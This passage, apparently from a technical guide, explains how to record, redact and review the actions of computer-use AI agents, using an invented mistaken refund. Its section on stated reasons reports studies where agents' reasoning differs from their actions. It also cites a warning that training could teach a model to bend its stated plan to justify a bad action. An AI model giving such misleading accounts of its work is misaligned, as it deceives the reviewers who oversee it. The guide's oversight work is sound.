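A call log is easier to redact because the data is already in named fields. For `create_refund`, the shop could keep the order number and amount and remove the customer's email address. The halo-record tool stores redacted summaries and hashes of the arguments, never the original values. Zorz notes that it redacts by matching common patterns, so it could easily miss a customer's medical history in a free-text "reason" field. Plain hashes also protect short values poorly. A four-digit order number has only 10,000 possibilities, so anyone can hash them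 all and compare the results with the stored hash. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes, which an outsider can't reproduce without the secret key.

Redacting a screenshot first requires finding the private information in it, and AI models have been bad at this. For *GUIGuard-Bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,080 screenshots from 241 agent runs on Android phones and Linux desktops, had people mark every private region, and then tested eight models. On average, the models could tell whether a phone screenshot contained anything private 89.0% of the time, but they found only 52.9% of the private items on phones and 13.5% on desktops.

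A model got credit only if it matched both the text and its position, so a mask based on a near miss might still have covered some of the missed items. The models, which included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also about a year old, and current ones may do better. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that automatic masking has made a desktop archive safe to share.

Wang and colleagues also tested how masking affects an agent's work. They had another model score the similarity between each model's plans with and without masks from 0 to 4, where 3 meant mostly consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 2.83, and one small model built for GUI work scored 0.55. The three general-purpose models tested on Android screens also clicked less accurately with black masks, hitting the right target 71% to 78% of the time, down from 97% or 98%.

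These results apply to masking before the agent sees the screen. Masking only the archived copy doesn't affect the agent, but it gives the reviewer less to look at. GUIGuard-Bench didn't test human reviewers, so the effect on review is unknown. In the refund example, the shop could safely hide the customer's name and address, but a filter that also hid order numbers and payment details would remove most of the evidence.

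The type of mask also affects how much private information leaks. Wang and colleagues asked two models to recover private items from masked screenshots. Black boxes protected 93.4% of items against one model and 98.1% against the other, and most of the leaks came from regions human annotators had missed. Replacing the text with realistic substitutes protected only 81.2% and 87.4%. In an archive, a reviewer could also mistake an invented name for a real one. *CAPED* (2026), a privacy tool for phone agents, uses obvious placeholders such as [PERSON_1], which would let a reviewer follow the same person from step to step without learning who they are.

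A reasonable compromise is to review masked copies day to day and keep encrypted originals for disputes. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder gives each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can open just those three. The hash chain covers the small records but not the encrypted contents, so the shop can later destroy an original without breaking the chain, though nobody can then check what the screenshot contained.

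### Failures and their signs

Many recording failures come from timing. A typical harness waits for a fixed delay after each action and then takes a screenshot. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes two ways this goes wrong. The harness can take the screenshot before the page is ready, or the screen can change while the model is generating its next action. In the second case the action is "stale", meaning it was valid for the screen in the screenshot but not for the screen where it landed.

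A stale click can mislead a reviewer. Suppose the agent aimed at "Refund item", but the buttons moved up while the model was generating the action, as in the wrapper example, and the click landed on "Refund full order". The click looks correct on the screenshot the model was given. Only the fresh image from just before the click shows that the buttons had moved.

A screenshot can also be taken too late. In an experiment in *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), the agent's success rate stayed at 96% when the interface paused for it, but on a live interface the rate fell as notifications disappeared sooner. If "£62.00 refunded" appears for two seconds and the harness takes its screenshot after three, the record won't show the amount.

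Accessibility trees have a similar problem when the harness doesn't save one at every step. The recorder in *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), built to capture how people use a computer, saves a new tree when the user switches windows, or when the tree has changed after a 15-second cooldown. If the user clicks during the cooldown, the latest saved tree may be outdated.

Each of these failures usually leaves a sign in the record.

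| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Screenshot before the page loaded | The after-image shows a loading symbol or matches the before-image, and the next image changes with no action between them |
| Screen changed while the model was thinking | The image the model saw and the before-image differ at the clicked point |
| Brief message missed | The shop's system has a refund, but no image has a confirmation |
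| Wrong scale | Clicks repeatedly fall on blank space, all shifted in the same direction |
| Typing in the wrong window | The window title is unexpected, and the text doesn't appear in the after-image |
| Outdated accessibility tree | The tree lists controls that aren't in the screenshot |
| Several actions before one screenshot | Consecutive steps share an after-image |
| Missing record | Step numbers jump, or the agent starts a step on a page that no recorded action opened |
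| Clocks that disagree | An approval has a later time than the action it allowed |

A program can check for many of these signs if the harness has kept the original evidence. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for auditing computer-use agents, rebuilds each run from its screenshots, event logs and the prompts the model received, without using the stored verdict. In all 48 runs counted, the rebuilt outcome matched the stored one. The researchers designed the check themselves after the experiment, so it tests whether their records were consistent and is not an independent audit.

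## Working out which control a click hit

A reviewer who reads `left_click (912, 540)` needs to know which control was at that point. If the harness saved the coordinates, the scale and an accessibility tree, a program can often identify the control and write "pressed the button 'Refund full order'" next to the click. The program has to convert the coordinates using the scale and then look up the control in the tree, and a mistake in either step can put the wrong name in the log.

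Tools that recorded human users were already describing clicks in sentences in the 2000s. *CoScripter* (Leshed, Haber and colleagues) describes an IBM system that recorded what a person did in a web browser as readable text and shared the scripts on a wiki. Udell (2007) reprinted a script for updating a Facebook status in *the social scripting continuum*, with steps such as `click the "Login" button`. One step had originally named a "Password" button that didn't exist. Anyone could find that error by comparing the step with the page, but it would have been much harder to spot in a pair of coordinates.

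Windows 7 came with a similar tool, Problem Steps Recorder, later renamed Steps Recorder. According to Microsoft's *Windows Error Reporting Problem Steps Recorder*, it let developers reproduce what a user had done before a crash. It saved a screenshot of each click with a sentence giving the action, the control's name and type, and the window. Microsoft's instructions give the example "user left-click on Text Editor (edit) in Untitled - Notepad". The tool didn't record typed text, so its account of the refund would have left out the order number. Microsoft has stopped developing it, and *Steps Recorder deprecation* suggests screen recorders instead. These produce a video, which someone has to watch to find out which buttons the user pressed.

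### Converting the coordinates

The model chooses a point on the screenshot it received, which is often smaller than the screen. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the conversion:

*screen x* = *model x* × (screen width ÷ screenshot width)

*screen y* = *model y* × (screen height ÷ screenshot height)

For the refund click, this gives:

912 × (2560 ÷ 1280) = 1824

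540 × (1600 ÷ 800) = 1080

That point is 20 pixels below the top edge of "Refund full order". If the model had clicked 30 pixels higher on its screenshot, at (912, 510), the click would have landed at (1824, 1020), inside "Refund item". The two buttons are only five pixels apart on the model's screenshot.

A small error in the scale can therefore attach the wrong button's name to a click. Suppose the program that labels the clicks reads the screen height as 1504 because it leaves out a 96-pixel taskbar. The vertical factor becomes 1.88 instead of 2, and 540 converts to 1015, which is inside "Refund item". The log then shows the agent pressing the correct button, and the reviewer will look elsewhere for the missing £43.50. A large error, such as forgetting the scale, is easier to notice because the point usually lands on blank space.

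The image in the record may also differ from the one the model received. Anthropic's service shrinks any screenshot above a size limit before the model gets it. For Claude Opus 4.7, the limit was 3.75 megapixels when Anthropic published the guide in May, and a full-size capture of the worker's screen is about 4.1 megapixels. If the harness sends that capture and applies the model's coordinates to the full-size screen without rescaling them, its clicks can miss their targets.

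The safest way to identify the control is to start from the coordinates the harness sent to the operating system, because they show where the pointer went even if the harness calculated them wrongly. Anthropic also recommends drawing the model's clicks on the screenshots when investigating failures. If the mark is on one button and another is named in the log, the reviewer should check the coordinate scaling first.

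### Looking up the control

Browsers, Windows and macOS each have a function that takes a point and returns the control there. The functions use different coordinate systems, so the same refund click can have three different pairs of coordinates.

| Platform | Function | What it measures | Refund click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | `document.elementFromPoint(x, y)` | Distance from the top left of the visible page | (1824, 910), if the browser's tabs and address bar fill the top 170 pixels |
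| Windows | `IUIAutomation::ElementFromPoint` | Physical pixels on the desktop | (1824, 1080) |
| macOS | `AXUIElementCopyElementAtPosition` | Points from the top left of the screen | (912, 540), if each point is two pixels wide and two tall |

The web example assumes that neither the browser nor the operating system is enlarging the page. The Mac example uses the model's coordinates unchanged. Anthropic warns that screenshots on a Mac often have twice the resolution of the screen coordinates. In that case, a screen 2560 pixels wide is only 1280 points wide, and doubling the model's coordinates would send the lookup to the wrong place.

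**Web pages.** MDN's *Document* describes `elementFromPoint` as returning the topmost element at a point. If that element is a piece of text or an icon inside the button, the harness has to move up the page structure until it reaches the button. The function also doesn't look inside embedded pages. If the shop's refund buttons came from a payment company and sat in a frame, it would return only the frame. The harness would have to run the lookup again inside the frame, with coordinates measured from the frame's corner. The browser's security rules may prevent a script on the shop's page from doing this, so the harness may need access through the browser itself.

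Windows lets users enlarge everything on the screen, which creates a second set of coordinates. Microsoft's *UI Automation and Screen Scaling* gives the example of a button designed at (100, 48) that moves to (125, 60) when the user enlarges the display by 25%. Finding the control at a point requires the scaled coordinates, but Windows gives many programs the unscaled ones for the pointer's position. In a question on Microsoft's developer site, *Get the ElementFromPoint (IUIAutomation) from the 2nd scaled monitor*, a programmer reported getting the wrong control on a second monitor enlarged to 125%. The points the programmer tried were all far above the control under the pointer.

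TeamDev's *public class AXUIElement* documents a version of the macOS lookup for Java programs. The lookup takes an application and a position measured from the top left of the screen, and returns the accessibility object there.

These functions work on the live screen, so the harness should call them just before it clicks. A successful click often closes a menu or replaces a page, and a lookup afterwards may return whatever took the button's place. Microsoft notes that on Windows the lookup can fail because the control disappeared before the function finished, and suggests trying again. Retrying is reasonable for a screen reader, but after a click it could return a control the agent never touched.

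A reviewer working the next day has to use the saved tree instead. For the refund page, part of it might be:

```
window "Order 4471"             x    0–2560   y    0–1600
  group "Order actions"         x 1660–2000   y  960–1150
    button "Refund item"        x 1700–1960   y  990–1050
    button "Refund full order"  x 1700–1960   y 1060–1120
```

The window, the group and the second button all contain (1824, 1080). A program would normally choose the innermost one, the button. That rule fails if a dialog was covering the button, because the dialog's rectangle and the button's both contain the point. The tree has to record which window or layer was in front, or the reviewer has to check the screenshot.

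### When the tree has no name

If the lookup returns nothing useful, the next best evidence is text in the screenshot. Optical character recognition (OCR) finds the words and their positions, and a program can then pick out the words at the click's position. For the refund, this method would probably find "Refund full order", the same answer as the tree.

OCR is weaker evidence because a word on the screen may not belong to a control. A "Refund" heading looks much like a "Refund" button, and the text doesn't show whether a button was enabled. The text also fills only part of a button, so a program often has to accept the nearest text instead of text exactly under the pointer. If the agent had clicked in the gap between the two refund buttons, the program could have wrongly matched the click to one of them.

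If a control has no text, a person or an AI model has to describe what the picture shows, such as "grey bin icon at the right of the mug's row". Calling the icon "Delete" would add a guess about what it does. The log should keep the description with a crop of the screenshot and mark it as visual evidence.

### Tactile's ladder of evidence

*Tactile*, published by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in July, puts these sources of evidence in the same order. It uses accessibility data first, then OCR, and falls back on the screenshot when neither is reliable. The agent receives a list of possible targets, each labeled with the source of its evidence. If OCR finds "Refund full order" in the same place as an accessible button, Tactile can combine the two into one better-supported target. Words inside a drawing area remain a separate target supported only by coordinates.

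These labels help the reviewer because a name from OCR needs more checking than one from the accessibility tree. Without them, both would appear in the log as "Refund full order", and the reviewer couldn't tell which one came from OCR.

Tactile also separates the choice of target from the action and from the check afterwards. An invented entry for the refund might read:

```
target:  button "Refund full order"
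source:  accessibility, OCR
action:  press
check:   "£62.00 refunded" appeared on the page
```

Where the application allows it, Tactile presses the button through the accessibility system instead of moving the mouse. This is an element action, so the record includes the target and nobody has to recover it from coordinates. If the check finds only weak evidence that the action worked, Tactile records that too.

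Tactile saves the full set of targets as well as the shorter list it gives the agent. A reviewer can then tell whether the right button was missing from the tree, left out of the shorter list or available but not chosen. In the refund example, both buttons would be on the list, so the reviewer could rule out a missing target and look at why the agent chose the wrong one. Tactile shortens the list because accessibility trees can be very large. In one recorded run of scheduling a Zoom meeting, the number of elements rose from 52 to 468 when the date picker was open.

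The researchers tested Tactile with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on tasks from macOSWorld, a benchmark of work in Mac applications. Each score is the percentage of tasks that Codex completed within 100 steps.

| Tasks | Codex alone | Codex with Tactile | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.1% | 50.0% | 8.9 |
| Good accessibility data | 45.2% | 55.3% | 10.0 |
| Poor accessibility data | 27.8% | 33.3% | 5.6 |

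The smaller gain on applications with poor accessibility data fits Tactile's design, since it has less information to use there. But the difference is weak evidence, because the percentages are consistent with Codex going from 10 successes to 12 on 36 tasks, and the two gains are almost the same size relative to where Codex started.

A second test ran four agents on 96 tasks. The score "with Tactile" used the best result for each task from three settings, one of which was the agent without Tactile, so it could never be lower than the score without Tactile. All four agents scored higher with Tactile, but extra attempts alone could have raised their scores. *Tactile* describes the score "with Tactile" as an upper bound.

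Both tests measured whether agents finished their tasks. Neither had people read the records, so they don't show whether Tactile's labels help a reviewer find a mistake or save time.

### Where the name is missing or wrong

Icon buttons are a common problem. An application's accessibility data can identify a control as a button without giving it a name, and the log then records only "pressed button". OCR can't help if the button has no text. The best remedy is for the application's developer to add a name.

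Drawing areas are harder to fix because a web canvas, for example, may appear in the page structure as a single element even if it contains a whole spreadsheet or map. *Tactile* found the same problem in the video editor CapCut, whose menus and dialogs had usable accessibility data but whose timeline and trim handles needed visual control. "Clicked canvas" is an accurate entry for a cut in a video, but it leaves out where the cut was, so the coordinates and the screenshot are still the main evidence for this kind of work.

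On a remote desktop, the local lookup can fail to identify the control for every click. The worker's computer may receive only a picture of the remote machine, so the lookup returns the remote-desktop window no matter which button the agent clicked. A harness that can run a program on the remote machine can do the lookup there. Otherwise, it has to rely on OCR and the picture.

Anthropic also warns that some browser dropdowns open as part of the operating system, not the page, so a capture of the page doesn't include them. Looking up the click in the page structure won't identify the menu item either, and might return the page element underneath.

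A misleading tree can supply a wrong name that looks reliable, which is harder for a reviewer to notice than a missing name. On Windows, the application helps determine which control is at the clicked point. Microsoft's *IRawElementProviderFragmentRoot::ElementProviderFromPoint Method* says the application should return the control that would receive the mouse input, but a faulty application can return something else. Microsoft's *Navigation Through Hit Testing and Screen Location* says an older Windows interface can return a control hidden behind another window.

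Websites can mislead in a similar way, because a developer can give a button an accessible name that differs from its visible text. If the shop's developer made the "Refund full order" button by copying the code for "Refund item" and forgot to change the accessible name, the log would record a click on it as "Refund item". A program can catch this by comparing the name from the tree with the text from OCR and flagging any conflict. *Tactile* lists stronger checks of this kind as future work.

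When a click is stale, the log should name both the control the model aimed at and the control at the click point. For example, if the refund buttons move up between the screenshot and the click, a lookup in the tree saved with the screenshot returns "Refund item", while a live lookup just before the click returns "Refund full order". The reviewer needs the live result to see that the agent pressed the wrong button, and the saved one to see that the model didn't choose that button.

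Even a live lookup leaves a short gap before the click. Reading a whole tree takes longer than looking up one point, and in the Zoom run it took Tactile between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds each time. A harness can save the full tree first, then look up the click point as its last step before clicking.

### When the right name isn't enough

Even the correct name of a control may not show what a click did, because the same button can do different things in different places. In *HATS*, Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026) sort such actions into three types to produce better training data for GUI agents. The same ambiguities affect anyone reading a log.

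| Type | Example from *HATS* | Similar case in the shop | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context dependency | A "+" button creates a folder on one screen and adds a contact on another | Each item on the order has its own "Refund" button | The page and the row containing the button |
| Sequential dependency | A person can confirm a deletion only after starting it | "Confirm" completes whichever refund the agent chose earlier | The earlier steps and the text of the dialog |
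| Visual ambiguity | "OK", "Confirm" and "Done" look alike but have different effects | Two refund buttons of the same size, one above the other | The exact name and a screenshot with the click marked |

An action can belong to more than one type. If the agent presses "Refund" beside the mug and then "Confirm" in a dialog, the reviewer needs to know which row the first click was in and which earlier choice the second click confirmed. A log with only the two button names would be the same whichever item the agent refunded.

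Shao and colleagues also have some evidence of how much a written account can leave out. An AI model turned recorded phone sessions into written instructions, and an agent then tried to follow them from the same starting point. On average, the agent reproduced only 26% of the recorded actions. This rose to 40% after three rounds of comparing the agent's run with the recording and adding missing details to the instructions. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the agent's own mistakes rather than flaws in the instructions.

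In one of their examples, the agent failed when the first instruction left out a date. It succeeded when the revised instruction told it to go to October 26 and then click "Confirm". The button had the same name for any date, so a log entry for that click would need to include the date selected at the time.

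## Inferring what the agent was trying to do

Once a reviewer knows that the agent pressed "Refund full order", they can ask why, because the remedy depends on the reason. If the agent thought the customer wanted the whole order refunded, the shop should look at how its workers phrase requests. If the agent meant to press "Refund item" and missed, the shop needs to put more space between the buttons or replace the click with a named API call.

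### Three meanings of "intent"

"Intent" can mean the request (what the user asked for), the agent's aim (the result the model was working towards when it chose an action), or the usual purpose of the actions (what taking those steps normally achieves). A click on "Refund full order" has the same usual purpose whoever makes it.

| Meaning | In the refund example | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
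| Request | Refund one damaged mug | The worker's message and any later change to it |
| Agent's aim | Unknown; either the mug or the whole order | The model's stated reasons, the screenshot it saw, the steps before and after, its closing message |
| Usual purpose | Refund the whole of order 4471 | Named controls or calls, typed text, screenshots |

A reviewer can tell that something went wrong just by comparing the request with the action's usual purpose. The agent's aim helps explain the error, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the request or the usual purpose, because the aim is recorded directly only in text the model wrote, such as the `intent` field in Google's action format.

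### How well people read purpose from clicks

*Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measure of how well people can infer a purpose from actions and screenshots. The study used existing recordings of people doing known tasks on websites and Android phones. Two language-technology practitioners who hadn't seen the recordings before each wrote down the most likely goal of 50 web sessions and 50 Android sessions. An annotator compared their descriptions with the true tasks.

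Two people can describe one task in different words, so the researchers needed a test of equivalence. Task *A* "satisfies" task *B* on a particular site or app if every reasonable way of completing *A* also completes *B*. If *F*(*A*) is the set of reasonable trajectories that complete *A*, the condition is:

*F*(*A*) ⊆ *F*(*B*)

Two task descriptions match if each satisfies the other, and partially match if only one does. For example, buying a ticket for the earliest train to Edinburgh satisfies the task of buying a ticket to Edinburgh. These descriptions only partially match, because a ticket for a later train would satisfy the second but not the first.

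The refund shows why a reviewer should check both whether the agent did what was requested and whether the request covered everything the agent did. Refunding the whole order arguably satisfies "refund the mug", because the order includes the mug, so a reviewer who made only the first check might conclude that the agent had completed the request. The second check reveals the extra £43.50, because a request to refund the mug doesn't cover the rest of the order.

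The two practitioners did well, though not equally well by every comparison:

| Comparison | Match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web: description and true task | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Web: one person and the other | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Android: description and true task | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Android: one person and the other | 94% | 4% | 2% |

On Android, the two people agreed with each other far more often than they correctly identified the agent's actual goal. Agreement from a second reviewer therefore adds less support than it might seem to, because both reviewers may be making the same natural guess from the same incomplete evidence.

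One cause was that the task was sometimes already done. Somebody told to turn on Wi-Fi might open the settings, find it already on and stop. The recording then shows no attempt to change anything, so the annotators inferred a more general goal, such as showing the Wi-Fi settings. Studying the screenshots more closely wouldn't have helped. The shop would have the same problem if its agent opened order 4471, saw that a colleague had already refunded the mug, and closed the page.

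Other sessions had too many possible explanations. In one, a user chose a truck for its 12-inch wheels, but it was also the cheapest on the list. Both annotators wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck, which was the more common reason for such a choice.

Reviewers of agent runs will probably do worse than 80% and 76%. Those figures come from human sessions, and Berkovitch and colleagues assumed that each session achieved its goal. They discarded recordings that didn't, along with some that had display faults, which removed 17% of the Android examples they checked and about 5% of the web ones. In a successful session, a reader can work backwards from the last screen, because whatever the person achieved is what they wanted. For the refund, a reader using this method would conclude that somebody wanted £62.00 returned to the customer. The study can't show how much accuracy would fall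 on failed agent runs.

### Summarizing first and interpreting later

*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google team's two-stage method for inferring goals with models small enough to run on a phone. Human reviewers could follow the same order.

In the first stage, a model summarizes each step with the previous and next steps as context, because the next screen often shows what a click did. The model lists the relevant details on the screen and, separately, what the user did. It also fills in a third field, labelled "speculative intent", which the software discards. The models tended to guess at purpose even when not asked to, and giving the guesses their own field made them easy to remove.

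A second model reads the summaries and writes a single goal for the session. The researchers trained it on recordings with known goals, but first deleted from each goal any detail that the summaries didn't contain. Without that step, the model learned to invent details.

They scored the results by breaking the true and inferred goals into separate facts and comparing them. The F1 score combines the share of inferred facts that were true with the share of true facts that the model inferred, and a perfect score is 1.

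| Model and method | Web | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, one prompt for the whole session | 0.659 | 0.594 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, two stages | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompt for the whole session | 0.730 | 0.634 |

With the two-stage method, the small model performed about as well as a much larger one. Removing the neighbouring steps lowered its web score from 0.752 to 0.711. Using free-form summaries, with no separate field for guesses, lowered it to 0.731. The second drop is only slightly larger than the typical variation of 0.016 when the researchers repeated the scoring, so the evidence is stronger for looking at neighbouring steps than for discarding speculation.

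The Android recordings stored taps as coordinates. Before the first stage, Cohen and colleagues used the accessibility tree to convert each tap to a control name, and drew a red box around the control on the screenshot. The model received something like "Refund full order, click" instead of a pair of numbers. The researchers didn't test the method on bare coordinates, so it's unclear how much the names contributed.

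Some apparent errors came from the reference goals used for scoring. One Android task was to delete all emails from a particular sender, but there were none, so the goal could not be inferred from the recording. When experts wrote new goals for 100 recordings based on what the recordings showed, the two-stage method's score on those recordings rose from 0.596 to 0.701.

Summaries also lose information. On the web sessions, the first stage left out 16% of the facts in the true goals, and the second stage dropped 18% of the rest. A reviewer who reads only a step-by-step summary of an agent run may miss an important detail, so it is worth checking the original screenshots for steps that moved money.

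#### Text without screenshots

An element log with control names can reveal a good deal about the goal behind the actions, even without images. In *SummAct* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a model received only the text of each control and the operation, such as selecting "Pickup" from a box named "Reservation type". It grouped these actions into sub-goals and wrote an overall goal. The researchers compared its goals with the true ones using cosine similarity, which measures how close two sentences are in meaning and gives identical sentences a score of 1. SummAct scored between 0.755 and 0.802 on websites and 0.842 on phones.

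The words on the controls mattered. During training, the researchers gave double weight to words that carried details of the actions. Without this weighting, the model described a search for a campground in Orlando from March 29 to 30 as a search for hotels in Orlando in March. It did not use the clue to the campground, a button named "Find a KOA" after a campground chain.

Similarity scores are a poor guide to whether an inference is good enough for a review. "Refund the mug on order 4471" and "refund order 4471" would probably get a high similarity score, but the difference cost the shop £43.50, and the satisfaction test would distinguish them.

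#### Newer model results

In Berkovitch and colleagues' human-checked evaluation, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the true task in 44% to 59% of sessions, well below the two people. These early model scores are now out of date.

*FC-MIR* (Yang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) later tested a newer model and used a dataset that included sessions performed by GUI agents. Four experts rated the summaries that the model, Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro, wrote of 30 phone recordings. The summaries earned 91% of the available points for accurate details and 90% for a reasonable account of the intent. A reasonable account can still be wrong, as "book the cheapest truck" was. In a separate test on 20 real users' sessions, a small model's summaries overlapped much more with the reference text when the model was given a sequence of frames instead of only the last one. The final screenshot alone is therefore a weak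 basis for inferring a goal, even when the session went well.

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test using real phone logs from 90 people, who recorded their intentions as they switched between apps. Each test example ran five goals together, and the model had to separate and describe them. After training on the benchmark, small models placed the boundaries between goals correctly at least 96% of the time, but their descriptions reached a similarity of only 0.47 to 0.50. Boundaries often coincide with a change of app, which is visible in the log, while the reason for opening the app may not be.

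Models without this training, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 0.11 to 0.32 on the descriptions. Current models would probably do better, but no model can recover the Wi-Fi goal from a recording that contains no sign of it.

### Whether the agent's stated reasons can fill the gap

Many agents write a few sentences of reasoning before each action, but several studies have found that the action an agent describes often differs from the one it performs. A log entry such as "I'll click Refund item for the damaged mug" is therefore not enough to establish what the agent was trying to do.

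Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, compared both with the correct action at each step. They used a separate model to read the agent's reasoning, together with the screenshot and any history, and predict which action it implied. This gives four possible outcomes:

| | Correct action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning implies the correct action** | Both right | Execution gap |
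| **Reasoning implies another action** | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

Across six models and three phone benchmarks, execution gaps made up 2.3% to 21.8% of steps and reasoning gaps 2.1% to 10.6%. These figures exclude steps where the reasoning and the action were wrong in different ways.

Those are shares of all steps, whereas a reviewer is usually looking at a step that went wrong. The more useful number is the share of wrong actions that followed correct reasoning:

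execution gap ÷ (100% − correct actions)

For GUI-Owl-7B on a benchmark of Chinese apps, 56% of wrong actions came with correct reasoning (21.75 ÷ (100 − 61.00)). Across all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, the share ranged from 15% to 56%. Correct reasoning beside a wrong action was fairly common for these agents, and anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed the mistake.

The measurements are rough. The model that interpreted the reasoning agreed with human judgments 77% to 94% of the time, so some of the gaps are probably its own errors. The matching rule was also strict enough to count differences that few reviewers would care about. In one example of a "reasoning gap", the agent wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, but it correctly pressed the phone's own back button instead.

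It is also unclear how much increasing model size helps. Dong and colleagues report that execution gaps shrank with size but stayed above 10% even in models with 72 billion parameters. But their results table lists a gap of about 9% for 7-billion-parameter models from the same family on the same benchmark.

#### What disagreement and agreement show

More recent results suggest that training can narrow the gap. In *PACT*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a phone agent to carry out its correct plans more reliably. Among the steps their rules could judge, the agent's action matched its stated plan 83.7% of the time with ordinary training and 89.7% with theirs. In one mismatch, the agent with ordinary training stated a plan to tap a "+" button in Pinterest but launched the app instead.

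They also collected 23 steps where the ordinary agent had stated a valid plan and then launched an app instead. When they gave the agent the same screenshot and its own reasoning again and asked only for the action, it chose correctly in 13 cases. These were known failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the result shows that a correct plan in the log doesn't guarantee that the plan controlled the action.

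Agreement between an agent's stated plan and its action also doesn't mean that the plan was right. Cai and colleagues looked at 24 steps, from another set of difficult ones, where two trained versions of the agent both acted as they had said they would. One version's plan was correct in 18 steps and the other's in 13. They also warn that rewarding agreement during training could teach a model to adapt its stated plan to justify a bad action. Its logs would then look more consistent without being any more informative about why it acted.

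Disagreement between an agent's reasoning and its action is still a useful warning. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026), the action was correct in 73.7% of steps where it agreed with the reasoning, and in 18.3% of steps where it didn't. A reviewer with limited time should check the inconsistent steps first. The consistent ones need checking too, since more than a quarter of them were wrong.

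A program can find the most obvious contradictions. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes a training method with a rule that compares words about typing, clicking or scrolling in the reasoning with the action, along with details such as the text to type or the direction of a swipe. This check would catch an agent that planned to type and then clicked. It could easily miss the refund error, because "click Refund item" and a click at (912, 540) are both clicks. Catching that error requires the name of the control under the pointer.

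Almost all of this evidence comes from phone agents, many of them built on small open models, so the rates may not apply to a large commercial model working on a desktop. Whatever the exact rate, the reviewer should compare an agent's stated reason with its action before relying on that reason as evidence of the agent's aim.

### What a named call adds

`create_refund(order_id="4471", scope="order")` leaves little doubt about its usual purpose. It also rules out a misplaced click as the explanation for the error, such as the agent aiming at "Refund item" and landing a few pixels too low. The model can still choose the wrong value for `scope`.

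The call still doesn't give the agent's reason. If the log also contains the reasoning "refund only the mug", a program can compare that with `scope="order"`, because both are text. A developer could add a `reason` argument to the call, but the model would write that too, so it would need the same checks as the reasoning.

Named calls would help with some of the cases that Berkovitch and colleagues' annotators could not work out. An agent told to turn on Wi-Fi might call `set_wifi(enabled=true)` even if Wi-Fi was already on, and the log would show the attempted change. A more careful agent might call `get_wifi_status()`, see that Wi-Fi was on, and stop, so the log would not show that the task was to turn it on. In the truck example, `book_truck(truck_id="T17")` is no more informative than a click on the truck, but an earlier `search_trucks(wheel_size=12)` would show why the agent chose it.

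Default values weaken the inference. Suppose `scope` were optional and the shop's software defaulted to "order" when the agent left it out. The log would contain only `create_refund(order_id="4471")`, and the agent might never have considered how much to refund. If the argument is required, as in the earlier WebMCP example, the agent has to supply a value that a reviewer can examine.

Berkovitch and colleagues tested screen recordings only, so their results can't show how much more often people would identify the purpose from named calls.

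### Writing an intent finding

Reviewers should separate the three meanings of intent in a written finding, because the evidence for each differs. The following order also prevents the model's explanation from shaping the reviewer's first account of what happened.

1. **Copy the request.** Use the user's own words and include any later message that changed them. Note limits that the words imply, such as "one mug".
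2. **Describe the usual purpose of the actions.** Work from the controls, calls, typed text and screenshots, with the steps on either side in view. Leave the agent's stated reasons unread for now, and put any guesses about its aim in a separate note.
3. **Compare the two in both directions.** Ask whether the actions complete everything in the request, then whether they do anything beyond it.
4. **Read the stated reasons for the steps that matter.** Record whether each one agrees with the action, including the exact control or argument.
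5. **List the rival readings.** For each, name the evidence that would support it or rule it out. The agent may have misunderstood the request, chosen the wrong target or acted on an outdated screen. *NaturalGAIA* (2025) gives the example of a pop-up that appears while the model is still deciding what to do.
6. **Give the usual purpose and the agent's aim separate confidence ratings.** "High" can mean that different kinds of record agree and no rival fits. "Moderate" means that one reading fits best but a rival remains, and "low" means that two or more fit about equally well.

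Here is an invented finding for the refund, supposing that the harness saved the model's reasoning:

```
REQUEST
Refund one damaged mug on order 4471.
Source: worker's message.

USUAL PURPOSE OF THE ACTIONS
Refund the whole order. Confidence: high.
The control name, the marked click and the £62.00
confirmation agree.

COMPARISON
The action refunded the mug, but also every other item.

The agent was probably trying to refund only the mug (moderate confidence). Its stated reason was "Click Refund item for the damaged mug", but the click landed on "Refund full order".

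Both buttons are in the same place in the image the model saw and the image taken just before the click, which rules out the explanation that the page moved before the click. The agent may still have aimed at the whole order, despite its stated reason.

WHAT COULD CHANGE THIS FINDING
A closing message describing the full refund as intended.
```

Without the stated reason, the reviewer would have low confidence about the agent's aim, because a misplaced click and a misunderstood request would fit the record about equally well. If the agent had used the named call and given no reason, the reviewer could rule out a misplaced click but couldn't tell whether the agent had misunderstood the request or entered the wrong value for `scope` by mistake.

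## Replaying a session and establishing what changed

The evidence so far that the agent refunded all of order 4471 is a click on "Refund full order" and an on-screen message reading "£62.00 refunded". The shop still needs to know whether £62.00 left its account exactly once and whether anything else changed. Replaying the session can answer part of this, but "replay" can mean three different activities, one of which could pay the customer again.

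### Three kinds of replay

**Viewing the recording** means stepping through the saved screenshots and actions without running anything, so it is safe. It shows what the agent could see, but not anything the harness failed to capture or what the same click would have done on a different page.

Replaying the actions on the live system shows what they do today. This is weak evidence of what happened in the original run, because the order, the page and the software may have changed since. The actions also have real effects, so successfully replaying the refund issues a second one.

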